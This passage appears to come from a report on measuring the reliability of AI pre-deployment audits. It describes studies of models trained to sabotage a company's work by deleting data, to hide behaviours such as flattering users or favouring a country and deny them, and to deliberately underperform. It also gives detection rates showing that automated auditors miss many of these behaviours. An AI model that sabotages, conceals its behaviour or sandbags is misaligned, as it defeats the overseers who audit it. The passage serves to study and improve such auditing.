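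It can also plant a fault in the AI model itself. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested Anthropic's audit this way. They trained three models to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data, and mixed them with two harmless ones. A researcher who does the same job in real audits had two hours to tell them apart, using reports from an automated auditor, and got all five right. The automated auditor's summaries and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It had also recorded clear evidence against the other two, but there were thousands of transcripts, and the researcher found that evidence only by reading some of them.

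Catching three out of three saboteurs is limited evidence of a reviewer's reliability, because a reviewer who catches only 37 per cent of saboteurs would still catch three in a row about 5 per cent of the time. The saboteurs also made no attempt to hide, so we can infer little from the result about models that do.

Larger tests show that *d* depends on the auditor's tools and on how the model was trained. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring one country, and trained the models not to admit to them. An automated auditor using ordinary conversation identified the behaviour in 35.5 per cent of attempts, and in 58 per cent with the best extra tool. That tool raised the figure to more than 80 per cent for models that had learned the behaviour from written descriptions, but helped much less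 with models that had learned it from example conversations. Another tool lowered the overall rate to 22.3 per cent. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports an earlier test in which an automated auditor found seven of ten planted behaviours.

Human reviewers are harder to test many times, because they can't judge the same planted model blind twice. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), about models that deliberately perform below their ability, used ten models and one team of reviewers, and concluded that this was too few to estimate a detection rate. If a team catches 16 of 20 planted faults, its true rate could plausibly be between 58 and 92 per cent, a range that includes both of the detection rates in the table. To distinguish a *d* of 0.8 from one of 0.6 reliably, a company would need about 80 planted faults for each team. It could get that many by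 planting small faults in documents, but probably not by training whole models.

A company can also use planted faults to estimate how many real ones its reviewers missed. If reviewers catch 16 of 20 planted faults and also find eight real ones, they have probably found about 80 per cent of the real faults and missed two. This works only if the planted faults are as hard to find as the real ones, and they may well be easier, because somebody had to think of them.

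The test can also change the reviewers. Airports already add fake images of weapons to X-rays of passengers' bags to train screeners and check their performance. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) found that people caught more rare targets when the researchers mixed in extra ones, apparently because they came to expect targets more often. But the benefit was mostly limited to targets like the extra ones. If a company plants only file deletions, its reviewers may get better at finding deletions but not anything else.

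### Measuring advice and overrides

The effect of advice is harder to measure because nobody counts the faults it prevents. A company could run the gatekeeper's secret tests on a model before and after the advisor's changes and count how many failures disappear, but some might have disappeared anyway as the builders improved the model. To isolate the advisor's effect, the company could randomly assign advisors to half of its minor updates and compare the results with the other half, though collecting enough serious faults may take years.

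Overrides are the easiest of these quantities to count if a company records its holds. The US Food and Drug Administration must publish its reviewers' reports on each new drug it approves. In *Disagreements Within the US Food and Drug Administration*, MacGregor, Zhang and colleagues (2020) read the reports for the 174 drugs approved from 2011 to 2015 and found disagreement about approval in 12 cases (6.9 per cent). In 11 of the 12, the agency attached a condition, such as further study after the drug went on sale. Disagreements that nobody wrote down would be missing from the count.

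The 6.9 per cent is not an estimate of *o*, because the reports cover only approved drugs. The agency would have overridden a small share of objections if reviewers had also objected to 100 drugs that it rejected, but nearly all of them if reviewers had objected to no others. *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* covers votes by the agency's outside advisors from 2010 to 2021, including votes on drugs the agency never approved. The agency went against 25 of 207 votes on first approvals, and in 20 of those cases it approved a drug that the advisors had voted against. The override rate would be those 20 divided by the number of votes against approval, not by all 207.

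An AI company would need the same denominator, so it would have to record every hold, including those that ended with a cancelled release. It should not count a release as an override if the builders fixed the fault first. To estimate *o* itself, someone would later have to judge which holds were justified.
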